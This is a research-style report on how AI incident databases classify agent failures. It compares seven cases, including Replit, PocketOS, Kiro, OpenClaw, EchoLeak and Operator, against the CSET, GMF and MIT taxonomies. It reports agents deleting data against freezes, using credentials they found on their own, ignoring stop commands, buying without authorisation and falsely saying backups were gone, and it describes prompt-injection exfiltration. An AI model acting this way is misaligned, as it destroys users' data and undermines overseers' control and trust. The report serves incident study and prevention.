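# Classifying and retrieving AI agent incidents so that different failures can be told apart

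## AI agents, incident records and the two ways of finding similar cases

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools, such as a command line, a browser, a payment account or a programming interface. Agents write and run code, answer customers, buy things and administer computers. Some have also deleted data, moved money they should not have moved and changed systems without being asked. Public databases of AI incidents record these events alongside chatbot errors, deepfake adverts and car crashes, to help people who build or oversee AI systems avoid repeating them. This only works if someone investigating an agent failure can find similar earlier ones. The databases can be searched by category or by text, but both methods are difficult to use well because it is hard to define what makes two failures similar.

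### The parts of an agent

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides an agent into parts. The central part is a model, today usually a language model, which takes in text and produces text. Scaffolding is the program code around the model that assembles its input, turns its output into calls to tools and returns the results to it. The developer adds a system prompt (standing instructions that accompany every use), and the user sets the task. Tools include browsers, coding environments and accounts, such as a bank account. The agent's credentials (its passwords, keys and permissions) determine what it can do with each tool.

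These parts work in a loop. The model proposes a command, the scaffolding runs it and returns the result as text, and the model proposes the next command. Something can go wrong at any point. The scaffolding may cut off the error messages, so the model gets no indication that its repair failed. A web page may contain instructions that an attacker wrote for the agent to find, which is called prompt injection. The agent may also misread an ambiguous request. Any of these failures can have the same visible result, such as a deleted folder.

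A chatbot's mistake has no effect beyond the text until a person acts on it. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) accordingly tells editors that a wrong answer is usually not an incident if nobody relied on it, while an invented legal citation becomes one when it enters, say, a court filing. An agent's mistake may take effect without a person acting on it. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which an agent with remote command-line access to its user's computer changed the system so badly that the computer became unusable. To describe that failure, one needs to know what access the agent had, what it did with that access and whether anyone could undo the result, and these questions don't arise when a chatbot only displays a false sentence.

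Atherton and McGregor apply the label "agent" only to cases where sources show consequential action in several steps, through tools, permissions or connected systems. A product does not qualify just because it has tools or is advertised as "agentic".

### Incidents, hazards, reports and variants

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of 38 countries, defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of certain legal protections, or damage to property, communities or the environment. If such harm could plausibly follow but has not, the OECD calls the situation a hazard. For example, it is an incident when an agent wipes a company's database, but a hazard when a researcher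 finds that strangers could trick the agent into doing so.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) defines an incident somewhat more broadly, as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. The definition includes "alleged" because the editors do not adjudicate. Atherton and McGregor count a near harm if a robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because a built-in safeguard worked. An agent that stops at a working checkpoint, where a person must approve before it continues, would usually be left out for the same reason, so the database is a poor source for learning which safeguards succeed.

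A report is one source document, such as an article, a court filing or a company's disclosure. A record, called an incident ID in the AIID, groups all the reports of one event under one number. When *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) introduced the database, record 3 already held 18 reports on the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. A later lawsuit or regulator's notice about the same event goes into the existing record.

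Two further terms, "issue" and "variant", come from McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*. After two years of running the database, they had a queue of submissions that did not fit the definition of an incident. At least nine reports, for example, described facial recognition that Israeli forces used at Palestinian checkpoints, but the editors knew of no particular person whom the system had misidentified. They proposed a second tier, the issue, for an alleged harm that has yet to occur or that nobody has yet detected, so that they would not have to reject such reports or stretch the meaning of "incident". They modelled it on the CVE list in computer security, a public numbered list of known software flaws, which treats a flaw separately from the event in which data leaks through it. An AIID issue is close to an OECD hazard, and Paeth,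 Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, announced that they would align the two. The editors' guide of October 2026 still uses "issue".

The checkpoint example also led to the variant. If reports of misidentified people started to arrive by the hundred, each new record would take an editor's time, and the hundredth would add little information to the first. McGregor and colleagues therefore let editors file an event as a variant of a known incident if it has the same causes, does similar harm and involves the same AI system. The variant's number is added to the incident's identifier, so variant 3 of incident 72 would be AIID:72.3.

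The last condition is a problem for agents. If two companies' agents delete customer data for the same reason, neither event is a variant of the other, because the systems differ. Atherton and McGregor offer a looser "related incident" link for such pairs. But editors may also use that link for a shared actor, campaign, lawsuit or response, and according to the guide, it should not be read as proof of a common cause.

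### Three databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) began as a project of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that technology companies fund and run jointly with civil society groups, and it opened to the public in November 2020. Another non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it with support from the Digital Safety Research Institute. A few people select and write up the incidents. The database lists only two incident editors, Daniel Atherton and Sean McGregor, and credits Atherton with contributing 902 new incidents. It held a little over 300 incidents in 2022 and over 750 in 2024. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) gives 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports for March 2026, based on a tracker at MIT. By mid-November, the highest incident number on the database's home page was 1828. This is not a count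 of incidents, because editors retire numbers when they merge duplicates. Incident 1828 concerns AI agents that tried to exploit the website of the research organisation Epoch AI during a safety test. The incidents shown next to it involved a doctored video of a Slovenian surgeon, a self-driving bus that hit a stone wall in Japan and a voice-cloning romance scam in Taiwan.

The growth of the AIID is a poor measure of how often AI fails. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports 148 new records for May to July 2026, including a cluster from Kosovo that exists because Atherton chose to search back through the local press there.

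The OECD's monitor relies on software instead. An OECD expert group on AI incidents develops it with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, and its first phase began in 2023, according to the OECD's *AI Incidents* page. It takes its articles from Event Registry, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Software also writes each entry's summary and the explanation of why it is an incident or a hazard. In early December 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards. The entries for two days that month included a South Korean pupil who cheated in exams with a hidden camera and AI, Samsung's plan to unveil a humanoid robot, and EU investigations into AI agents that had escaped their test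 environments and attacked outside organisations.

AIAAIC stands for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies. It grew out of a personal list kept by Charlie Pownall, who works in reputation management. Like the AIID, it draws mainly on news and trade media and takes public submissions, which editors review. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) treats the two as the prominent databases that are still actively maintained. The best recent evidence of AIAAIC's size is indirect. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged all three collections as of September 2026 and found 2,872 distinct incidents since 2016 in the AIID and AIAAIC together. The AIID's numbering had not passed 1828 even two months later, so roughly a thousand or more of those incidents must be only in AIAAIC.

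For the same merger, Allmendinger and colleagues kept an entry from the OECD's monitor only if it reported harm that had occurred and an AI system had contributed to that harm. This screening, along with merging duplicates into the other two databases, reduced the monitor's large total to 6,129 incidents.

### Two ways of searching, and who searches

McGregor built the AI Incident Database (AIID) with both category and text search from the start. Category search filters the records by fields that someone has filled in, such as sector or company. Text search finds reports containing the words a user types. In 2020, searching for "translate" returned 40 reports, including one about a man whom police arrested after a machine translated his "good morning" as "attack them". Newer programs can take a whole report and rank others by similarity of meaning, which they compute from lists of numbers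 called embeddings. Filters cannot distinguish between incidents that share the same categories, and text search cannot find details that journalists left out of their reports.

People search incident records for different reasons. Editors need to know whether a new article belongs to an existing record, and *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes a retrieval program to help them decide. Regulators want to see which harms are growing and where. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems are to report serious incidents to public authorities, which will have to sort the reports. Investigators with a broken system and several possible explanations look for earlier cases with a known cause. Safety engineers have no incident yet and want to prevent one.

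### Same event, same harm, same mechanism

These users are asking three separate questions, and a list of "similar incidents" can answer any of them without showing which.

An editor needs to know whether two reports describe the same event. Dates, names and places mostly settle this, and similar wording helps. Allmendinger and colleagues first grouped records that were dated within 45 days of each other and whose titles and summaries shared enough distinctive words. They then had a language model divide each group into events. They instructed it to keep records apart when unsure, because wrongly merging two incidents erases one of them, which is worse than leaving a duplicate. Duplicates still appear in live systems. On 4 December 2026 the OECD's monitor carried two entries on the same fall in the price of Bitcoin, both attributing it to fears that AI would break the currency's encryption.

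A regulator counting incidents asks whether two events did the same kind of harm, such as losing money or exposing personal data, even if the events themselves differ. Allmendinger and colleagues sorted their incidents into 24 such kinds. One of them, "lack of capability or robustness", covers wrong actions by a car or robot, a failed classifier, and an agent deleting files. This grouping is reasonable for their purpose, which was to check whether companies had warned investors of a risk, because a warning written in advance can only name a kind of harm. But the grouping does not help someone who wants to know why the agent deleted the files.

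The investigator and the engineer ask whether two events failed by the same mechanism. Three records from Atherton's list show that grouping incidents by mechanism can give different results from grouping them by harm. In the first, somebody on the platform X reportedly used a prompt in Morse code to make a trading bot transfer $200,000 in tokens. In the second, somebody used a clone of a daughter's voice to help extort $13,000 from her father in Washington. Both incidents caused financial losses, but the trading bot obeyed a stranger, whereas the voice generator did what its user wanted and the person it fooled was human. In the third, a petition to a Brazilian labour court reportedly contained a hidden instruction meant to manipulate the court's AI tool. Although no money was at stake in that manipulation, the court case belongs with the trading bot because in both an outsider planted text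 for an AI system to follow as a command.

The AIID's editors do keep some agent cases together. Eleven of the 148 new records form a group that Atherton calls "Agentic systems, cybersecurity, and operational misuse". It includes the trading bot, the court petition, an agent that reportedly tried to delete its user's emails despite commands to stop, a set of phishing sites that criminals allegedly built with Google's Gemini, and a ransomware operation driven by a language model. Atherton offers these groups only as broad themes, and this one is adequate as a theme. However, an engineer who wants agents to obey stop commands would have to read all eleven records to learn that only one is relevant.

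Paeth and colleagues state the AIID's goal as making similar incidents less likely to recur. The OECD pursues this less directly, by giving policymakers evidence and letting operators learn from each other's cases. McGregor's model was commercial aviation, where deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, in part, he argues, because the industry archives and studies its accidents. Aviation files contain expert investigators' findings on technical and human causes, whereas the AIID's files contain mostly journalism. Ezell and colleagues point out that public reports usually lack the agent's logs and reasoning, which investigators could use to establish a cause.

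Some remedies work whatever the cause. A backup restores data no matter what deleted it, and a spending limit caps the loss whether the agent was hijacked or confused. But these remedies leave the fault in place, and the other fixes needed depend on the fault. If an agent ignores a stop command, it needs a stop that works from outside the model. If an agent follows instructions planted in the text it reads, such a stop would help little unless somebody noticed in time, so the developer has to screen what the agent reads or restrict what it can do afterwards.

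McGregor's example of a useful search requires the same of a database. An engineer building image recognition for a self-driving car should be able to find the case of a woman in China whom an automated system publicly shamed for jaywalking because her picture was on the side of a passing bus. The car might also mistake a printed face for a person. The two systems have different purposes and would do different harm, and a search for "self-driving car" would be unlikely to find the woman's case.

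## Seven agent incidents to test a classification on

One way to test a classification of agent failures is to apply it to a few well-described cases and see which ones it groups together. Most of the seven below became known because they were striking, so they don't show how often agents fail. They do differ in ways that matter to an investigator. In some the agent disobeyed an instruction, in others nobody had forbidden what it did, and in one an attacker wrote the instruction. Each account covers the agent's task, access and instructions, what it did, who could have stopped it, and what anyone managed to undo.

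The agents' logs are mostly private, so the most detailed account usually comes from the person who suffered the damage, followed by the vendor who replied. Several accounts also rely on the agent's own explanation, which a language model writes after the event when the user asks for one. That explanation may not match what happened during the run.

### Replit's agent and the code freeze, July 2025

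Replit is a platform where people build software by describing what they want in ordinary language. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using Replit's agent to build an app for that community. According to SaaStr, the deletion came after nine days of work. The agent could write to the app's database. At that time a Replit app had only one database, used for both development and live data, which Lemkin had not realised. The "production database" in the headlines was therefore the same one the agent used for its everyday work.

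Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze" (Fortune, 2025), under which the agent was to change nothing without his approval. He also said he had warned it eleven times in capital letters. Many retellings repeat this detail, but what the warnings were about is less clear. SaaStr connects them with code changes during the freeze. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes the remark after describing a video in which Lemkin listed other faults, including a database of 4,000 invented people. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation. Lemkin concluded that the platform could not enforce one, and on 20 July, after the deletion, the agent broke a freeze again.

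In messages that Lemkin posted and Gizmodo reported, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" when it saw what looked like an empty database. It then ran a command that deleted the records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies. None of these accounts explains why the database looked empty, although that seems to have triggered the failure.

Lemkin learned of the deletion afterwards, too late to stop it. The agent then told him that he could not roll the database back because it had destroyed every version. He tried anyway and recovered the data. The agent's confident but false account of its backups is a good reason to treat its talk of panic with caution too. Lemkin later told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised a postmortem and announced separate development and production databases, better rollback and a mode in which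 the agent can only plan. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

### PocketOS's database, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage bookings and customer records. It kept its data with a hosting company, Railway, and its developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, describes a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, the storage that holds a database.

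To do that, the agent needed an API token, a password that programs use. According to Crane, it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Crane writes that Railway gave no warning that it could also delete production data, and offered no way to restrict a token by operation, environment or resource.

Railway's account differs on the last point, whether the customer could have chosen a narrower token. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, lists tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and says that this one had access to the whole account, the widest scope available. He concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious. He agrees with Crane that the agent found the token on the user's machine, although Railway's chief executive,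 Jake Cooper, spoke of an AI "granted" a token with full permissions, which suggests that somebody gave it the token.

Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent quoted a standing rule against destructive git commands (git is a program that tracks versions of code) unless the user requests them. Crane takes this as an admission that it broke its safety rules. The rule's wording did not cover a web request to a hosting company, though its purpose plainly did. The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If so, it misjudged how far its action would reach, but the only evidence that it made this guess is its own text.

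The deletion took a single request and, by Crane's account, nine seconds, which was too fast for a person to intervene. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they disappeared from view as well. Railway's software could have delayed the deletion, as its dashboard did for 48 hours, but the older programming interface that the agent used carried out deletions at once.

Accounts of how much data was recovered differ by date. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that the newest backup he could use was three months old. His customers had people arriving to collect cars and no record of who they were, and he spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the data from disaster backups that it keeps elsewhere. This took 30 minutes once its chief executive got involved, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI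 agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's post of 27 April confirming the recovery. An editor who relied on his first post would record a permanent loss of three months' data. Leib's report also wrongly describes Cursor as Railway's product, which would put the wrong developer in the record.

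### Amazon's Kiro and the Cost Explorer outage, December 2025

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon sells and that its own engineers use. Most of what is known about this case comes from the Financial Times, which spoke to four people familiar with the matter, and from Amazon's reply. In mid-December, engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, let Kiro make changes to a live system. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the task as fixing a bug. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and for about 13 hours customers in part of mainland China could not use AWS Cost Explorer, which shows their spending.

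Amazon employees told the Financial Times that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. Amazon said that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" because of a misconfigured role. The two statements are consistent, since the engineer had too much access and Kiro received all of it.

A second person would normally have had to approve the changes, but nobody did. The Financial Times reports that the engineers did not require that approval, while Wang and colleagues write that the agent bypassed the two-person sign-off. An engineer skipping a check is a different failure from an agent getting around one. The newspaper's version is closer to the people involved and fits Amazon's later decision to make peer review mandatory for production access.

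Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it takes any action. Broad permissions explain why Kiro was able to delete the environment, but neither Amazon nor the newspaper's sources say whether the engineer approved the deletion or had switched the request off. We therefore cannot tell whether a checkpoint failed or was absent.

In its published reply, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem, that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had enquired about it. It also rejected the newspaper's report of a second outage. The argument about access is partly right, since a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment. But access does not explain why deletion was chosen as the repair, and in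 its reply Amazon does not dispute that Kiro chose it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) records both accounts and gives 15 December as an approximate date. The service was restored, but it is unknown whether the deletion permanently destroyed anything.

### OpenClaw and the inbox, February 2026

OpenClaw is an agent that people run on their own computers and direct through chat messages. Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) describes as Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research", had tried it for weeks on a test inbox, where it worked well. She then connected it to her much larger main inbox. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to", but its access still allowed it to delete emails without her approval.

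The agent began deleting. Yue wrote that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini where it was working. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots she posted that show her ordering it to stop by instant message.

According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue's explanation is that the agent lost her instruction during context compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation exceeds that limit, the scaffolding replaces the older part with a summary, and the model no longer receives any instruction the summary omits. A large inbox would reach the limit much faster than a small one, which would explain why the agent had behaved well for weeks.

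Compaction explains the missing approval, but not why the stop commands failed, since Yue sent those later. The scaffolding may have held her messages back until the agent finished, or the model may have received them and carried on. The sources do not establish which happened, and they differ on the damage. TechBriefly reports more than 200 deleted emails, and the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), whose summary is machine-written, reports "hundreds". The AI Incident Database describes only an attempt to delete them. Yue's post supports the claim that emails were deleted. It is unknown whether she recovered them.

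### The telecom bot that kept sending technicians

Record 194 in the AI Incident Database is the least detailed of the seven. An Australian telecommunications company's fault-management bot sent technicians into the field far too often, and the company's automation team allegedly could not stop it. The record's summary omits the bot's instructions, why it repeated itself and how the team tried to intervene.

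It is also uncertain whether the bot was an AI agent in the sense used here. The record's number is so low that it very probably predates the language-model agents in the other cases, and the bot may have followed fixed rules. The case still belongs in a test set because the bot took a clear action with physical consequences and its operator could not halt it. A technician's wasted journey cannot be rolled back, although a company can cancel visits that have not yet happened.

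### EchoLeak, June 2025

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a user's emails and documents. Security researchers showed that an outsider could use it to steal data by sending the user an email, a prompt injection attack they named EchoLeak. When the user later asked Copilot an ordinary question, the software retrieved the email along with other material, and the model followed instructions planted in the email. It put confidential information into the address of an image, and fetching the image sent that information to the attacker.

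Accounts call the attack "zero-click" because the user never had to click on anything. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) adds that the retrieval took place during a session the user had started, a detail such accounts easily omit. The registry, a catalogue of 487 agent-related disclosures, treats automatic fetching as an action by the agent if no human choice intervenes, so a system that looks like a question-answering assistant can still count as acting.

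The user had no chance to refuse and would have noticed little. Microsoft stopped the attack by changing the service. Kumar and colleagues classify EchoLeak as demonstrated because nobody has documented a customer who lost data, although the title of the paper they cite calls it a "real-world exploit". The lack of a documented victim is weaker evidence that no data was stolen than it may seem, since a successful theft of this kind would leave the user little to report. Nobody could have undone such a theft either, because a company cannot recall a copied document the way it can restore a deleted database.

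### Operator and the eggs, February 2025

OpenAI's Operator was an agent that used websites through its own browser. Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at The Washington Post, asked it to find cheap eggs that he could get delivered. It bought a dozen through the grocery service Instacart for $31.43, including delivery and fees.

Fowler had asked the agent to find eggs and had not authorised a purchase. The agent had more access than the request required, because it could place orders through an account with a means of payment. OpenAI had presented confirmation before a purchase as one of Operator's safeguards, so Fowler should have been able to stop the order, but he was never asked to confirm it. OpenAI accepted that the safeguard had failed. The cause is unknown. The model may have misread the request as an order to buy, or it may have understood the request but not recognised the last click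 as a purchase.

### The seven side by side

In the table, "unknown" means that none of the sources named above for that case settles the point.

| Case | Task | Access held | Instruction on limits | Action | Who could have stopped it | What was undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Replit | Build an app | The app's only database | Change nothing without approval | Deleted the database | Nobody; the user learned afterwards | User rolled the data back |
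| 2. PocketOS | Routine work in staging | Token found in an unrelated file, valid for the whole account | General rule against destructive commands | Deleted production volume and its backups | Nobody in nine seconds; a delay in Railway's interface would have | Host recovered the data days later; the disruption remained |
| 3. Kiro | Repair a live system | The engineer's permissions, wider than intended | Unknown | Deleted and recreated an environment | A second approver; whether Kiro asked the engineer is unknown | Service back after about 13 hours; lasting loss unknown |
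| 4. OpenClaw | Suggest emails to delete | The user's main inbox | Wait for approval; later, stop | Deleted emails | The user, only at the host computer | Unknown |
| 5. Telecom bot | Manage faults | Sending out technicians | Unknown | Sent technicians repeatedly | Allegedly not the automation team | Unknown |
| 6. EchoLeak | Answer a user's question | The user's emails and documents | Attacker's instructions in an email | Sent data out, in a demonstration | Microsoft; the user had no checkpoint | No documented loss; Microsoft fixed the flaw |
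| 7. Operator | Find cheap eggs | An account that could pay | Confirm before buying | Bought eggs | The user, had it asked | Unknown |

Cases 1 and 2 look the most alike. In both, a coding agent wiped a small company's live database and wrote an apology that the founder posted online, and the data turned out to be recoverable. But they needed different fixes, because Replit's main fix was to separate development from production, and PocketOS already had that separation. Its token gave access to both. A narrower token might have prevented the PocketOS deletion, but it would have done little to help Lemkin, whose agent needed to write to the only database there was. Lemkin had also told his agent to change nothing, while Crane's agent had only a general rule.

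The PocketOS deletion may have more in common with the Kiro outage, even though the Kiro story is about an interrupted service at a large company and features neither a founder nor a confession from the agent. Both agents had a problem to fix and chose deletion as the fix. Both had permissions well beyond what the job required, and no second person had to approve the deletion. But Kiro's operator gave it its permissions, whereas the Cursor agent in the PocketOS case found a token itself. The Cursor agent also wrote that it had misjudged what its command would affect, and nobody has said whether Kiro made a similar mistake.

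In cases 4 and 5, a system kept repeating a harmful action while the people responsible for it tried to stop it, though one case involved an inbox in California and the other a fleet of technicians in Australia. We don't know whether the cause was the same, because the record of the telecom case does not establish how the team tried to stop the bot.

OpenClaw also resembles Operator in that each agent skipped an approval it should have sought. But Yue stated the requirement in a conversation, while OpenAI had presented Operator's as part of the product. Whether that difference is enough to classify two incidents differently depends on the rules for comparing them. Those rules need separate fields for the missing approval and the failed stop. EchoLeak is the only one of the seven cases with an attacker and the only one without a known victim.

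## What the AI Incident Database and its CSET taxonomy record about an agent

Editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) fill in a set of core fields for every record, and outside groups contribute taxonomies, whose labels appear on only some records. Neither the core fields nor the taxonomies include a field for how an agent used its tools, the limits of its authority, whether anyone could undo its action, or whether anyone tried to stop it. Much of this information is in the database's summaries and news reports, but users can't filter records by it.

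### The core fields

Krawczyk and colleagues list the core fields as an identifier, a title, a description, a date, the alleged deployer, the parties harmed or nearly harmed, and the implicated system. Editors have filled these in for nearly every record. A record's page also shows the alleged developer, the editor, and the number of reports, and has space for notes and links to similar incidents.

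The AI Incident Database's record of the PocketOS incident, *Incident 1469*, shows how these fields apply to an agent. It lists Cursor, Anysphere (Cursor's maker) and Anthropic as developers, PocketOS and Jer Crane as deployers, and PocketOS, its customers and car-rental businesses as the harmed parties. The field for implicated AI systems includes Cursor and Claude Opus 4.6, but also Railway's programming interface, which is not an AI system but the tool the agent used to delete the data. The field does not distinguish this tool from the AI systems.

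The AI Incident Database also assigns roles differently from one record to the next. *Incident 1152* lists Replit as both developer and deployer, and Jason Lemkin and SaaStr only as harmed parties. Yet Lemkin and Crane were in much the same position, since each let a vendor's coding agent work on his own company's data. A search for companies harmed by an agent they had deployed themselves would find PocketOS but miss SaaStr.

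Editors can link similar cases by hand. The Replit record links to one in which Google's Gemini command-line agent reportedly deleted a user's files after misinterpreting a sequence of commands. The PocketOS record, from nine months later, has no such link. A link records an editor's judgement that two cases are similar, but usually not the reason for that judgement.

### Three optional taxonomies

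The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* had three entries in September 2026, none of them made for agents.

The AI Harm Taxonomy of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, takes the oldest approach. Its definition of AI harm has four elements: an entity that experienced harm, a harm event or harm issue, a direct link to the behaviour of a system, and the use of AI in that system. Many incidents in the AI Incident Database do not meet this definition. According to the database's *CSETv1 Charts*, 59 of the 82 incidents that CSET coded in information and communication met it.

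CSET calls harm tangible if it involves observable injury, loss or damage. Annotators note whether such harm occurred, was imminent or was only possible later. Intangible harm usually cannot be observed directly and often depends on social norms. The fields for intangible harm cover access to public services, violations of rights, the involvement of minors, detrimental content such as misinformation, and unequal treatment of protected groups. The distinction between actual and possible harm is useful for classifying agent incidents because it would separate the PocketOS deletion from the EchoLeak demonstration.

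CSET also has an autonomy field with three levels. At level 1, the most autonomous, the system operates without simultaneous human oversight. At level 2, it acts by itself, but a human can observe and override it in real time. At level 3, it supplies information or suggestions, and a human chooses whether to proceed. The published wordings of level 2 differ slightly, because the charts page requires that a human "actively observes" the behaviour, while the field list, the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, requires only that a human be able to observe it. A coding agent left running while its user works in another window would therefore be at level 1 under the charts page's wording and possibly at level 2 under the field list's.

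Some of CSET's other fields sound more relevant to agents than they are. "AI tools and methods" covers technical building blocks such as neural networks or decision trees, not tools an agent uses, such as a command line or a payment account. Annotators could record Lemkin's code freeze in the free-text field for abnormal operating conditions, but according to CSET's instructions that field is usually blank. The instructions do work well for one test case, the Australian telecom bot, because annotators who cannot tell an AI system from an automated or rule-based one are to answer "maybe".

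The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy, which Nikiforos Pittaras maintains, classifies the causes of incidents. Annotators label the system's goal, such as face recognition, the technology behind it, and the technical failure. They mark each label as known, meaning almost certain, or potential, meaning probable. They also attach the passage from a news report that supports the label and can add their reasoning. This suits news coverage, which seldom confirms a cause. But the taxonomy covers only technical failures, and as Paeth and colleagues point out, the AIID also includes cases where AI did harm without a technical failure, such as malicious deepfakes. An incident involving an agent whose access token grants too many permissions is hard to classify, because the software may have worked as designed.

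The remaining labels come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks that researchers extracted from many earlier sources. A language model assigns these labels as part of a project by Simon Mylius. Each incident gets one of seven risk domains and one of 23 subdomains. Three other labels record the main cause as the reports present it (human, AI or other), the timing (before or after deployment) and the intent, meaning whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal.

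The share of AI Incident Database (AIID) records with labels differs widely between taxonomies. The counts on the database's *MIT* page added up to 988 incidents in July 2026. Wang and colleagues found 1,505 records in the AIID on 17 June, so roughly two thirds had MIT labels. CSET reports annotating nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, when the work stopped. Paeth and colleagues counted only 214 incidents with CSET labels in the database in 2024, and neither source explains the gap. They also counted 188 with GMF labels, a number that may have grown since. Krawczyk and colleagues write that most entries have only core metadata, which is true if only hand-applied labels are counted, but most records now have machine-assigned MIT labels.

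For agents, the date CSET stopped annotating matters more than the total, because six of the seven test cases happened after that date, in 2025 or 2026. Its annotators could have coded only the seventh, the telecom bot.

### Identical codes for different failures

The Replit and PocketOS records have only MIT labels. An early version of the Kiro record, from April 2026, had no taxonomy labels, and the AI Incident Database listed only one report for it at the time. In the table, "assigned" marks a label that the database displays. The other entries come from applying each taxonomy's published definitions or label names to the case.

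| Field | Replit | PocketOS | Kiro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT: subdomain | 7.3, lack of capability or robustness (assigned) | 7.3, lack of capability or robustness (assigned) | 7.3, lack of capability or robustness |
| MIT: main cause | AI (assigned) | AI (assigned) | AI, or human on Amazon's account |
| MIT: timing | Post-deployment (assigned) | Post-deployment (assigned) | Post-deployment |
| MIT: intent | Unintentional (assigned) | Unintentional (assigned) | Unintentional |
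| CSET: tangible harm | Occurred | Occurred | Occurred, if an outage counts as loss |
| CSET: AI meant to do the harm | No | No | No |
| CSET: autonomy | Level 1, or 2 if the user could have watched and intervened | Level 1 | Unclear; depends on whether the engineer approved the deletion |
| GMF: goal | Code generation | Code generation | Code generation |
| GMF: technical failure | None established | Possibly "Unsafe Exposure or Access" | Possibly "Unsafe Exposure or Access" |

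The Replit and PocketOS incidents have the same label in every MIT field, although they needed different fixes. Filtering for subdomain 7.3 returns 253 incidents, more than for any other subdomain. MIT defines 7.3 broadly, as failure to perform reliably or effectively under varying conditions. Subdomain 7.1 is for AI that acts in conflict with human goals or values, especially those of designers or users, and arguably includes an agent that ignores a code freeze. But the language model seldom assigns 7.1. Of the 261 incidents in the domain, only eight are in 7.1 and the three other subdomains combined.

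The MIT labels work better when there is an attacker. Subdomain 2.2 covers vulnerabilities that lead to unauthorised access, data breaches or manipulation of an AI system, so EchoLeak would fall there. A user could start by setting such attacks aside, but would then have difficulty telling apart the cases where an agent failed without an attacker.

In the Kiro case, MIT's label for the main cause depends on whose account the coder follows. MIT counts improper use of an AI system as a human cause, which fits Amazon's explanation of "user error". The Financial Times's account, in which Kiro chose to delete the environment, points to AI. CSET links a technology to a harm if the harm might not have happened had the technology acted differently, so Kiro's behaviour is linked to the outage even if Amazon is right about the permissions.

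Of the three taxonomies, only GMF has a label that might group PocketOS with Kiro and leave Replit out, which is closer to how these cases failed. That label is "Unsafe Exposure or Access", which the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page lists as a known failure in 47 incidents. The page doesn't define the label, and the annotators may have meant something quite different from an agent's credentials, since the most common goals among GMF's incidents are autonomous driving, face recognition and chatbots. The page lists code generation as a potential goal in one incident.

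The AIID's editors met a similar problem with cars. Paeth and colleagues write that separate records about the same vehicle models can have different causes, and they contrast unexpected braking on a highway with misidentifying a stop sign. The braking record is about a pile-up in a tunnel, allegedly after a Tesla in self-driving mode braked suddenly. Judging by its title, the other record they cite is about a Tesla that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light, which may not have involved a crash. By MIT's definitions, both cases would get the same labels: AI, post-deployment, unintentional, lack of robustness.

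But Paeth and colleagues are mainly concerned with the news reports, which often lack the technical detail needed to tell one accident from another. One record, about a US regulator's investigation, covers more than a dozen fatal accidents. A field for the trigger would separate the tunnel incident from the moon incident, because the trigger is already in both titles, but it would stay empty for many of the other accidents.

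### Tools, authority, reversibility and failed stops

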